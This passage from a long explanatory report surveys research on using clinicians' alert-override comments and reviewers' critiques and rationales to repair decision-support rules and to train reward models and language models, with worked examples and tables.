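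Personal habits are harder to see in a single reason. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgment. The researchers turned each judgment and its explanation into a vector e, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the pair of sentences into a vector q of length one. They then removed the part of e that pointed in the same direction as q:

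e′ = e − (e · q)q

This removes much of the effect of an explanation's topic. A classifier trained on such vectors identified which of the four people wrote a single explanation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50 explanations by one person. Averaging preserves the writer's habits, while the remaining differences between topics largely cancel out. If those differences are independent, they shrink by a factor of the square root of 50, or about seven.

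Some of these habits are only matters of wording, such as length or the use of "might", but others may be real differences in judgment. For example, two annotators can notice the same overlapping words, but only one may treat them as enough evidence. Four people are also much easier to tell apart than thousands. But if a few prolific reviewers supply most of a dataset, a model could easily learn their phrases and standards as if everyone shared them.

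### How far the comparison with medication alerts goes

The table compares the usual conditions in the four settings. Most of the entries about AI review are reasonable expectations, not measurements.

| | Medication alert | Agent's pull request | Chatbot answer | Paid annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | High, in the middle of an order | Lower, as the request can wait for days | Set by the user | Depends on pay and deadlines |
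| Cost of a bad reason | Possible lawsuit | Public argument with other developers | A worse next answer | Loss of work |
| Expertise | Clinician who can open the patient's chart | Maintainer who knows the project | Anyone, perhaps new to the topic | Screened, but new to the task |
| Repetition | Often the same few alerts | Varied changes | Varied requests | Many tasks in one format |
| Expected reader | A pharmacist, a court or nobody | The contributor or the agent | The chatbot, at once | Editors and researchers |

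The analogy holds well for missing reasons. The Veterans Affairs prescribers gave no reason for 53% of critical overrides, which is within the range for rejected pull requests, even though their form was supposedly mandatory and GitHub's comment box is optional. The analogy also holds in that menus influence the reasons doctors give, much as guidelines and charts influence annotators.

The comparison is weaker for liability. A maintainer who rejects a bug fix has little reason to fear a lawsuit, so defensive phrases like "will monitor" should be less common. Annotators also have a reason to be defensive, because a vendor can drop them for poor work, and "more accurate and complete" is a safe reason to give. None of these studies measured how often people choose a reason because it is safe.

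Who reviewers expect to read their reasons probably affects what they write a great deal. Some maintainers address the agent directly, as in "@copilot fix the merge conflicts", and chatbot users know that the model will respond to what they type. Both have a reason to be specific that a doctor closing a pop-up lacks. But these studies didn't vary whether reviewers expected anyone to read their reasons, so the effect is a guess. The effect of repetition is also a guess. Researchers have timed doctors dismissing alerts within three seconds, but the studies of pull requests and annotation don't show whether reviewers there form similar habits.

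The largest gap in the research is whether reviewers' stated reasons are accurate. Pharmacists have checked doctors' reasons against patient charts, but none of the studies of AI review checked reasons against the code or the answers as systematically. Nobody can therefore say whether a reviewer's "this fix is incomplete" is more reliable than a doctor's "will monitor". For code, the check would often be easy. If a maintainer writes "build still fails", anyone can look at the build log, and a maintainer who closes a pull request as a duplicate usually names the other one, so the two can be compared.

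## Using reasons to decide what to fix

A reason for rejecting advice can show a developer what to repair, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the decision was made. Doctors' comments on the kidney disease alert that Samal and colleagues studied call for different repairs. One doctor rejected the recommended blood pressure drug with "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug, had once caused the patient dangerous swelling. The alert had a separate version for patients with a recorded allergy to these drugs, so the allergy may have been missing from the patient's list. Another doctor wrote "Not PCP" (not the patient's primary care physician), so the alert had reached the wrong person. A third wrote "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

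The medical advice may have been right in the last two cases, and changing it would fix nothing. If a clinician rejects good advice because he has never prescribed the drug, he needs help, and the software may not need fixing.

### Cranky comments

At Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, a student reading override comments noticed that some sounded angry. Some of the alerts that had prompted these angry comments turned out to be broken. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then tested whether comments could reveal such faults systematically, in *Cranky comments*.

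The researchers gathered about 36,000 comments that clinicians typed in response to alerts between May 2015 and March 2017. An alert appears when the conditions in a software rule are met, and 282 rules produced at least one alert in that time. For each of the 120 rules with ten or more comments, a reviewer randomly selected up to 50 comments and investigated the complaints using patient charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer then gave the rule one of three labels, which a second reviewer checked.

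- "Broken" meant that the rule had fired at least once when its stated logic said it shouldn't.
- "Not broken, but could be improved" meant that the logic ignored important information in the patient's chart.
- "Not broken" meant that the reviewer found neither problem.

Sixty-two rules were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were sound. The 75 faulty rules made up 26% of all active rules. The real share is probably higher, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with few or no comments. However, one wrong alert was enough to label a rule broken, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time.

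Aaron and colleagues also tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules so that a small team could start with the worst. They ranked rules by how often an alert received a comment, by the share of comments containing listed words or punctuation that signal annoyance, and by the share that a simple text classifier marked as worth investigating. They had trained the classifier on ten hand-labelled comments per rule.

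| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| How often alerts drew comments | 8 | 0.487 |
| "Cranky" words and punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
| Text classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A random ranking would put 12 or 13 faulty rules in the top 20. Counting comments was therefore useless, probably because clinicians often use the comment box to record something about the patient. The tone of the comments was much more informative, and the word list did almost as well as the classifier with far less work.

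These figures may make the method look somewhat better than it is. The team built the word list by searching the same comments it later ranked, and a rule could only be labeled "broken" if someone had complained about it. The network now emails every comment to its alert team each day, with the cranky ones highlighted. The comments average only 25 characters, so reading them all is feasible.

One comment was "you are stupid". It is worthless as a critique, but the rule that prompted it was faulty because it recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one.

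### From a complaint to a repair

In *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) describe how the Boston network (by then called Mass General Brigham) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville made this routine. Between January 2019 and June 2022, their clinicians left 623,270 override comments on alerts other than medication warnings. Clinicians could also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on the alert and type feedback for the team, and they left 2,639 comments this way.

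The table gives some of the repairs that Aaron and colleagues and Rubins and colleagues report.

| Complaint | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", on an alert about low or missing potassium results | The rule misfired if the potassium field held a word such as "hemolyzed" | The rule now needs a number. Alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week |
| "already received beta blocker", on an alert before heart surgery | The software's list of beta blockers lacked carvedilol | The team added carvedilol. Alerts fell by 97% |
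| "cyclosporine is eye drops!", on a reminder to test blood levels | The rule ignored how the patient took the drug | The team excluded eye drops. Alerts didn't fall noticeably |
| Patients with a sepsis alert didn't have sepsis | The alert didn't explain why it had fired | The alert now shows the risk factors and test results |
| An alert about a patient's "primary team" wasn't helpful | A small hospital didn't assign patients to teams | The team switched the alert off at that hospital |

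Only some of these repairs changed the rule's logic. The sepsis alert fired as often as before, but clinicians seemed to like it better, so alert volume is a poor measure of whether a repair worked.

A problem with carvedilol also prompted the comment "you are stupid" on a different alert. Rubins and colleagues say the drug is often missing from lists of beta blockers, so a team that finds it missing from one alert should check the others that use such a list.

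Feedback can also be fast. One site accidentally released a version of an alert about a rare drug interaction that fired for every adult patient. Complaints through the feedback faces arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours of its release. By then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. After the fix, it appeared in about 1.5 a day.

The researchers sorted a random 100 override comments and 100 feedback comments. About 19% said that the alert shouldn't have fired, 14% said that it had gone to the wrong person, and 22% gave a clinical exception such as "Patient discharging today". The researchers don't report how many of the 623,270 override comments led to a repair, and they chose their cases as illustrations, so we don't know how often a comment led to one. They say that the feedback faces gave a better ratio of useful comments to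 noise.

### Why unreliable comments can expose a fault

Many override comments are vague or false, yet these teams used them to find real faults. This can work because a real fault leads many people to write the same thing, while careless comments vary. Suppose that when a beta blocker alert works correctly, 1% of the comments on it wrongly claim that the patient already takes the drug. About two in 200 comments would then make this claim. If 20 do, chance isn't a plausible explanation, even if the other 180 are "x", "ok" and complaints about the software.

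The argument depends on people making their mistakes independently, and menus make this less likely. If thousands of doctors pick "will monitor" because it is the safest option or the first on the list, its popularity is weak evidence about the alert.

A single comment can be enough to justify a fix if somebody can check it. The team fixed the alert before heart surgery after one override comment, because they could confirm in the patient's chart that carvedilol had been given twice. The software's list was incomplete whether or not that was the doctor's real reason for the override.

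Such a team loses only the time it takes to check a chart when a comment is false. But if a developer trains a model directly on the comments, nobody makes that check, and the false ones can affect the model.

Even responses with no content can be useful in bulk. *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts*, by Antonescu, Goodman and colleagues, describes a feedback tool on about 400 alerts that had collected 1,956 responses by March 2025. Of these, 43% had no rating, which made them harder to analyse. But a sudden spike in unrated responses led the team to a faulty alert soon after its release. Spotting a spike means comparing an alert with its own recent past, or with what the team expects of a new alert. That may be why it worked when Aaron and colleagues' comparison of comment rates between rules didn't.

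#### Faults that nobody reports

Comments are less useful when people have stopped complaining. Prescribers at an Alabama hospital hardly ever reported wrong allergy information, but after examining drug records, Masud and colleagues suggested that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

Teams that count overrides still need to ask people why they override. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic produced nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11 warned that a patient lacked the right isolation precautions for an infection, and it surged in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with its users brought up several causes, including that the clinic had just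 stopped requiring everyone to wear masks for COVID-19.

An expert panel also discussed eight heavily overridden alerts whose numbers had stayed stable. It attributed the overrides to poor design for three alerts and to overlapping work by different staff for one. The other four existed to meet regulations. "This alert is useless" may be an accurate reason for overriding one of those four, but the hospital can't simply remove it.

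### Language models as readers of comments

Vanderbilt's clinicians typed 85,886 comments in the year to September 2023, an average of 239 per alert. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could summarise them. It used 3,919 comments on eight alerts, excluding single characters and entries such as "ok" and "n/a". Two physicians independently summarised the reasons given in the comments on each alert. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did the same and was instructed to quote three to five comments for each reason. Five experts then rated all 24 summaries on a five-point scale without knowing who had written each.

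The experts rated GPT-4's summaries 3.4 for completeness and the physicians' summaries 2.7. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy, and the experts found no invented reasons in GPT-4's summaries. GPT-4's summaries scored 4.0 for usefulness and the physicians' scored 3.9. The abstract calls this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.011 is above the paper's own threshold of 0.01.

A more complete summary of reasons can change how a team repairs an alert. For an alert about preventing blood clots, one physician listed six reasons, including active bleeding, a planned procedure and the patient's refusal. GPT-4 also listed that the clinician wasn't the patient's main caregiver and that the patient was about to go home. A team with the physician's list would probably add medical exceptions to the rule. With GPT-4's list, it might also infer that the alert was reaching the wrong people, sometimes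 too late. The study didn't test whether teams repaired alerts better with the summaries.

Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, had a newer model, GPT-5, sort comments from Stanford Hospital into fixed categories. An alert had prompted staff to record why a patient might be getting worse and what they would do about it. The comments were hurried notes, similar to override reasons, and the researchers discarded 153 of the 778 as uninformative. GPT-5's categories matched a human coder's for 82% of the causes and 83% of the actions (kappas of 0.76 and 0.78).

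Agreement between the model and the coder depended heavily on the instructions. In a trial on 40 comments about actions, telling the model to act as an expert in coding clinical comments and explaining where the comments came from raised kappa from 0.42 to 0.73. When the researchers uploaded a spreadsheet instead of pasting the comments as text, kappa was only 0.2 to 0.4, because the model often just matched keywords. The final figures may be a little high, since the model and the coder had already discussed their disagreements on a fifth of the data.

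Such summaries could also hide a rare but important complaint. If one doctor in 500 writes that an alert recommended a dangerous dose, that comment deserves attention even though it isn't a theme.

### Repairing an AI system

Developers can use comments in the same way when the software under review is an AI system. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe Hyperscribe, an AI agent that listens to a patient's visit and drafts entries for the health record. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe. The researchers sorted 107 pieces of feedback from clinicians over three months, and different complaints led to different fixes.

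Eight comments were about the agent confusing speakers, for example by recording a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's. The team rewrote the instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a speech recognition model that was better at telling voices apart. Another 22 comments were about problems with the controls. For example, users couldn't stop a recording while it was paused. The team redesigned the buttons. In 18 comments, clinicians said the notes were either too close to a transcript or too compressed. No single level of detail would have satisfied all of them, so the team let users specify their own style.

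Error reports fell from 79% of the feedback in September to 30% in December. This is encouraging, but these percentages measure the mix of comments, not how often the agent made mistakes. The share would also have fallen if clinicians had grown tired of reporting the same errors.

The company's own tests are another reason for caution, because most of the improvement they measured probably came from newer language models and not from the feedback. The company scored seven versions of the agent on 823 cases against criteria that clinicians had written. The median score stayed at about 84% through three rounds of changes to the instructions and software, then rose to about 95% when the team switched to newer models. However, the tests may not have captured everything that clinicians complained about, and changes such as better buttons wouldn't affect the scores.

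### Five types of override

In all of these cases, people read a comment, found the cause and chose a repair. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh and colleagues propose a framework that would automate much of this for an AI system that recommends treatments. It sorts overrides into five types, each of which updates a different part of the system.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What to update |
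|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't, such as that the patient isn't taking the tablets | The patient data that the system uses |
| Judgment | The clinician has the same information but disagrees with the advice | The reward model |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Neither model, so the override is left out of training |
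| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence, such as one that requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's information about the organisation |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Only a judgment override is a direct reason to lower the score the reward model gives the recommendation. For a capability override, the system could offer help instead. Singh and colleagues give the example of a nurse practitioner who hesitates to start a heart failure drug. The system would show that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within range, and suggest a dose and a time to repeat the blood test.

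The alert that fired for every adult was a programming mistake, which fits none of the five types. If the system treated those overrides as judgments, the reward model would learn that the warning was bad advice, when it was good advice for the few patients who needed it. Leaving workflow overrides out of training is sensible, but somebody should still read them. Singh and colleagues say a high rate of them points to an operational problem.

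The authors all work for a company, Altitude, and the framework grew out of its work with clinicians. The paper reports no empirical validation, though it says some is under way. Clinicians don't label their overrides with these types, so the system would have to infer them from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, and what other clinicians do with the same advice. It would also use any stated reason, which the paper calls "a direct if noisy label".

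The stated reason is probably least dependable when the problem is the reviewer's capability. "Not comfortable initiating", one of the paper's examples, is awkward for a professional to write in a record that managers can read. "Refer to cardiology" sounds better and may also be true. Hospitals already see overrides of this kind. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a machine learning analysis at Vanderbilt that found alerts staff dismissed because of problems with workflow, education or staffing.

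### Weighting reviewers by skill

Singh and colleagues are most concerned about advice that is correct but difficult to carry out. If most clinicians lack the skill to follow it, most of them will override it, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to rate the advice as bad. The system then stops giving it, an effect they call suppression bias.

Their remedy is to give more weight to skilled clinicians. Each clinician has an estimated capability κ between 0 and 1 for a particular area, such as heart failure, and the estimate can change over time. A clinician's decisions then get the weight

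β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ,

where β₀ is the weight that everyone gets and β₁ sets how much skill adds to it.

In the paper's example, 70% of clinicians override good advice and have a capability of about 0.2. The paper doesn't give a capability for the 30% who accept the advice or values for β₀ and β₁, so we assume a capability of 0.9, β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9. If each decision is a vote weighted by β₀ + β₁ × capability, each override has a weight of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and each acceptance has a weight of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Overriding then gets 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.196 and acceptance gets 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273, or 58% of the total.

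| Weights | One override | One acceptance | Share for overriding | Share for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| β₀ = 0.1, β₁ = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 42% | 58% |
| β₀ = 0.3, β₁ = 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 52% | 48% |

The good advice loses again in the last row, although the clinicians and their decisions are the same. In this example, acceptance wins only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀. Singh and colleagues say that the framework is robust to suppression bias "by construction", but in a weighted vote, its robustness depends on two numbers that somebody has to choose.

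The paper's formulas may not give the same result as a simple vote. They also put β(κ) inside the Bradley-Terry formula, where it multiplies the difference between two scores, so that skilled people's choices follow the scores more closely. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) models annotators' competence in a similar way. The notation for β(κ) doesn't make clear whether the weight should count in both places during training. If it does, the winner depends on the squares of the weights, and acceptance wins in the last row too, with 66%.

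Both calculations assume that the people who accept the advice are skilled. The paper describes a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought. If half of the 30% were like her, the case for accepting the advice would be much weaker.

### Judging reviewers by the model they train

The system has to estimate capability as well, and it does so by alternating between two steps.

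1. It holds the reward model fixed and estimates each clinician's capability from how well the reward model predicts that clinician's decisions. Clinicians whose decisions it predicts well get a high κ.
2. It holds these estimates fixed and retrains the reward model, giving more weight to the clinicians with a high κ.

It then repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This is circular, because clinicians count as skilled if they agree with the model, and the model learns mainly from those clinicians.

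A simplified version of the example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 70% of clinicians always override the advice and the other 30% always accept it, with β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9. If everyone starts with equal weight, the reward model learns to favor overriding, as the majority does. It then predicts the overriders perfectly and the others not at all, so the overriders get a κ of 1 and the others a κ of 0. In the next round, overriding's share of the weight rises from 70% to 96%, which makes suppression bias worse.

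Now suppose that the estimates start at 0.2 and 0.9, perhaps because the clinicians who accept the advice have more experience. Acceptance gets the majority in the first round, with 58%. The model then predicts those clinicians perfectly, and acceptance gets 81% in the next round. The answer has changed only because the starting estimates did, since the decisions are identical. Real clinicians vary more than this, which gives the procedure more information, but it could still settle on the wrong answer.

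Singh and colleagues recognise this problem and propose patient outcomes as an outside check. Once the two models have stopped changing, developers would test the reward model on cases with known outcomes that it hadn't learned from. If the actions it rates highly are associated with worse outcomes, developers would reject the model and start again, relying more on prior estimates of capability based on things like credentials, specialty and years of experience.

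This is a reasonable reply, since a hospital admission doesn't depend on whether a clinician agreed with a model. But outcomes are hard to interpret. Doctors may refer sicker patients to a cardiologist, and those patients may do worse even if the referral was right, so simply comparing outcomes would make good decisions look bad. Singh and colleagues accept that the check needs careful methods for separating cause from correlation, but they don't develop any. They also note that some outcomes never reach the data, for instance when a patient changes insurer or slowly declines at home.

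Developers who weight other kinds of annotators face the same circularity. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), annotators' weights change with how often they agree with the weighted consensus. Anyone who agrees more than half the time gradually moves towards the maximum weight. The researchers' model joins the vote once it is good enough, and they acknowledge the risk of feedback. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also alternates between estimating the true preferences and estimating how often each annotator gets them right.

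Some evidence suggests that reliability can be learned without an answer key. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that correctly ranked annotators of known reliability in all fifteen tests. The method was worse at estimating how reliable they were when each question had only two possible answers. On one such dataset, it gave even the reliable annotator a score of 0.28, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 on datasets with more options. Accepting or overriding advice is also a choice between two options, although a clinician who names an alternative treatment gives the system more information.

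Another approach is to give more weight to people who answer consistently, for example those who give the same answer on another day or when the options appear in a different order. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes this for reward models. This approach avoids the circularity because the weights don't depend on agreement with the model. But it would also give high weight to a nurse practitioner who refers every heart failure patient to a cardiologist because he doesn't trust his own skill, since his answers are consistent.

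Skilled clinicians can also share the same mistake. If the best doctors in a region all learned the same outdated habit, giving them more weight teaches the model that habit faster. Singh and colleagues warn about this. They also warn that if the system wrongly stops recommending something, nobody can accept or override that advice, so no new decisions can correct the mistake. This fault is harder to notice, and override rates may even fall, which looks like progress. They advise developers to track the advice the system no longer gives and to retest some of it from time to time.

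## Training reward models and language models on critiques

When developers train a model on unchecked critiques, the damage a bad critique does depends on how the training uses it. The table lists four training methods and what each requires of a reviewer's reason.

| Use of the reason | What the method assumes about it | Who wrote the reasons in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction for revising an output | It leads to a better revision | People at first, later AI models |
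| Something for the model to predict, besides the preference | It is a true description of the two outputs | An AI model that knew which output had won |
| A pointer to the features that should matter | It is true and drove the choice | Software that simulated a person |
| A standard for the model's own critique | It is true and covers the main faults | Paid annotators |

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), orders training methods by how much of a critique they keep, from the full text down to a single number.

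### A critique as an instruction for revision

The most direct method uses a critique as a guide for revising the text. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used this method to teach GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise Reddit posts.

1. A model summarised a post, and the researchers wrote what was wrong with the summary.
2. The model received the post, the summary and the critique, and wrote 20 revisions.
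3. Software picked the revision closest in meaning to the critique.
4. The researchers trained GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

Because of the last step, the trained model no longer needs a critique. After it trained on only 100 critiques, human evaluators preferred its summaries to those written by the Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% when GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries instead. The test had only 100 posts, so chance could explain that gap.

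The recipe worked less well with other people's critiques. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators wrote 5,000 critiques, each about a summary's most important shortcoming. After training on 100 of these, GPT-3 did worse than the model that had written the first drafts. Selecting the revision closest in meaning to the critique also worked no better than selecting one at random. The researchers suspect that their own critiques had described what a good summary would contain, while the annotators' critiques were more varied. A critique like "Mention that she has already moved out" resembles a good summary of the post, but one like "too vague" doesn't.

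The researchers therefore had a language model choose the revision that best followed the critique. Evaluators preferred its choice to a random revision 56% of the time. Choosing the longest revision would have scored 65%.

With all 5,000 critiques, the trained model's summaries beat human-written ones in 31% of comparisons. The human summaries this time were much better than the Reddit users'. Training on the unrevised drafts gave 27%, and training on the human summaries gave 29%. Preference labels did better than any of these when the researchers used them to train a reward model that picked the best of 64 summaries. Using both the critiques and the labels gave 51%, which suggests that each provided information the other didn't.

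The content of the critiques explains only part of the improvement. When the model revised a draft without seeing a critique, evaluators preferred the revision 59% of the time, compared with 64% when it saw one. Even without a critique, the model fixed the annotator's main complaint in 31% of cases.

This method doesn't need the critique to give the annotator's operative reason. An annotator may dislike a summary's tone but complain that it leaves out the dog, and adding the dog can still improve the summary. But the critique has to be right, because the selection step checks only whether a revision follows it. If an annotator misreads the post and writes that the summary should give the poster's age as 19, a revision with that wrong age will probably be selected, and nobody compares it with the post before training. The method's mathematical derivation even treats all the revisions as equally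 good because of "the high quality of human feedback".

#### Checking the revision

A wrong critique does less harm if somebody can check the revision. Checking is easiest for questions with known answers, as in mathematics. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such questions, Critique-GRPO, which extends GRPO, a common way of training on numerical scores. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is essentially its score minus the group's average.

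Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times and gets it wrong every time. All the scores are 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. In Critique-GRPO, the model then receives a critique of each wrong answer and tries again. If one revision is correct and joins the group with a score of 1, the average score becomes 1/9. The revision gets an advantage of 8/9 and each wrong answer gets −1/9, so the model can now learn from the question. Training also gives extra weight to the parts of a correct revision that the model would have been unlikely to write on its own.

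Detailed critiques helped the model much more than simply saying its answer was wrong. The researchers took questions that a 7-billion-parameter model still failed four times out of four after ordinary GRPO training. When told "The generated solution is incorrect", the model revised its answer correctly on 7% of these questions, and adding the correct final answer didn't raise the figure. Step-by-step critiques raised it to 55%, although only about 60% of the critiques counted as valid.

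In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques. The model trained with them averaged 47.1% on eight reasoning tests, compared with 42.7% for the best model trained on scores alone. For a stronger model, the averages were 68.3% and 64.5%. There are three reasons to be careful about crediting the smaller model's 4.4-point gain to the critiques.

- Critique-GRPO with the bare verdict already reached 44.6%, so the detail in the critiques added about 2.5 points.
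- When the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, training on a randomly chosen revision added 0.6 points and preferring correct revisions added 0.7. The extra weight for unlikely text added 3.1.
- Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from one test of 40 competition problems, on which the model solved 25 instead of 16.

The stronger model did almost as well (68.1%) when it wrote its own critiques, so an expert critic may not be necessary. None of the critiques in these experiments came from people.

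The versions also differ in how well they protect against bad critiques. In the versions with simple verdicts, software compares each revision with the known answer, so a misleading critique only wastes an attempt. In the version with step-by-step critiques, the verdict at the end of the critique sets the score, so a critic that wrongly approves a revision could reinforce the error. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which develops a related method, warns that training may reinforce the biases of AI-written critiques.

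A doctor's override is more like the Reddit summaries than the maths problems. A system can use a reason like "Dose too high for a patient on dialysis" to revise its recommendation, but there is no answer key to check the new dose against. A reason like "Will monitor" doesn't show how to change the recommendation, unless the system had left out the monitoring.

### A rationale as something else to predict

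Developers can also leave the outputs as they are and train the model to explain the preference. Just and colleagues did this by adding a term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than it was before training:

s(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

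Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y for prompt x, π₀ is the probability before training, and β sets the scale. The scores then go into the Bradley-Terry formula. With the added term, the penalty for each pair is

−log sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) − γ log π(rationale | x, both answers, the choice).

The second part shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the rationale, and γ sets its weight. Both parts adjust the same parameters, so a model that learns to explain why the short answer won may also start to write shorter answers.

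The researchers told a 7-billion-parameter model which answer had won in each pair and asked it to explain why. These rationales helped even though they were all post hoc.

On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to produce a model whose answers beat the starting model's about 60% of the time. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. The model trained with rationales also beat the DPO model in more than 60% of comparisons on both datasets. GPT-4o judged all of these comparisons.

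The rationales clearly affected how the model wrote. On the first dataset, answers averaged 2,021 characters from the DPO model and 364 from the model trained with rationales. Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when the rationales mention conciseness. This is good evidence that training teaches the model the qualities praised in the rationales. The model would presumably learn to be concise even if annotators wrote "concise" only because it sounded like a respectable reason.

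#### Rationales that are wrong or irrelevant

Just and colleagues also trained models on deliberately bad rationales. When they shuffled the rationales so that each went with the wrong pair of answers, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original rationales and lost 99%. When they instead reversed the meaning of each rationale, the resulting model won 10% and lost 87%.

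Both comparisons are with good rationales, so they don't directly show whether bad rationales are worse than none. They probably are, because ordinary DPO won somewhat under 40% of its comparisons with the rationale-trained model, far more than the 1% and 10% won by the models trained on bad rationales. Shuffling may have done the most damage because it taught the model to write about things that weren't in the prompt. Every rationale in these tests was bad, whereas a real dataset would contain a mixture.

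Vague rationales were less of a problem. The researchers compared detailed rationales with general ones that praised qualities such as clarity or directness. Models learned faster from the general ones, perhaps because the same qualities came up in many pairs. Both kinds worked better than ordinary DPO. A stock phrase that is true of the pair may therefore be useful here, though it would be useless as an instruction for revision.

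The paper's theoretical argument supports training with rationales less strongly than its experiments do. It compares upper limits on the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data. The limit for training with rationales is low only if knowing which answer was preferred is nearly enough to guess the rationale. A detailed rationale fails this condition because it depends on what the answers contain. The theory also concerns a model that receives the rationale as an input, whereas the model in the experiments has to predict it.

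Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found that training on rationales sometimes made models perform worse, and that the effect depended on how difficult the task was.

This method treats every rationale as the correct output for its pair. If a rationale praises the chosen answer's dates as accurate when they are wrong, the model still reduces its penalty by learning to repeat the praise. Each rationale should therefore ideally be true, though it doesn't have to be the reviewer's real reason.

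### A reason as a pointer to the features that matter

A reward model can predict every choice in its training data while relying on the wrong feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is always red during training, a reward model can score perfectly by favouring red. It then fails when a large blue box is next to a small red one.

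Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the stated reason to separate the two explanations. One network turns a recording of the robot's behaviour into a vector φ, and a language model turns the reason into another vector ψ. The method then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Each part makes its own contribution to the reward. In the stricter version of the method, training requires the part along ψ to predict the choice by itself and penalises any difference between the two remainders' contributions. (A further term stops the first part from taking over the whole reward.)

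Suppose that the reason is "the cube is larger", and that a model scores cubes by adding points for size and for colour.

| Cube | Points for size | Points for colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Small blue | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Large blue | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Small red | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the training data contain only the first two cubes, the model appears to do very well, because it scores the large red cube five points higher than the other and the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty is only 0.007. But it would score the small red cube higher than the large blue one. ReCouPLe predicts the choice from only the two-point difference in size, which gives a penalty of 0.13, and adds a penalty proportional to the square of the three-point difference in colour. Training therefore reduces the colour difference, and the large blue cube then scores higher than the small red one.

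However, the word "larger" doesn't show the model what size looks like. The language model has been trained only on text, and the other network learns during training which feature to place along the reason's direction. If the larger cube were red in every example, that network could place redness there and still predict every choice. The experiments avoided this by making the larger cube red in some tasks and blue in others, with the same reason for all of them, so that size was what the preferred cubes had in common. A reason should therefore be most useful when it recurs in cases that differ in other ways.

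The researchers tested this with simulated robots by swapping the colours after training. The table shows the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the correct behaviour higher, averaged across tasks.

| Training | Two tasks | Four tasks | Four tasks, from camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 71.0% | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| Reason as an extra training target | 71.0% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
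| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 88.0% | 87.8% | 98.5% |

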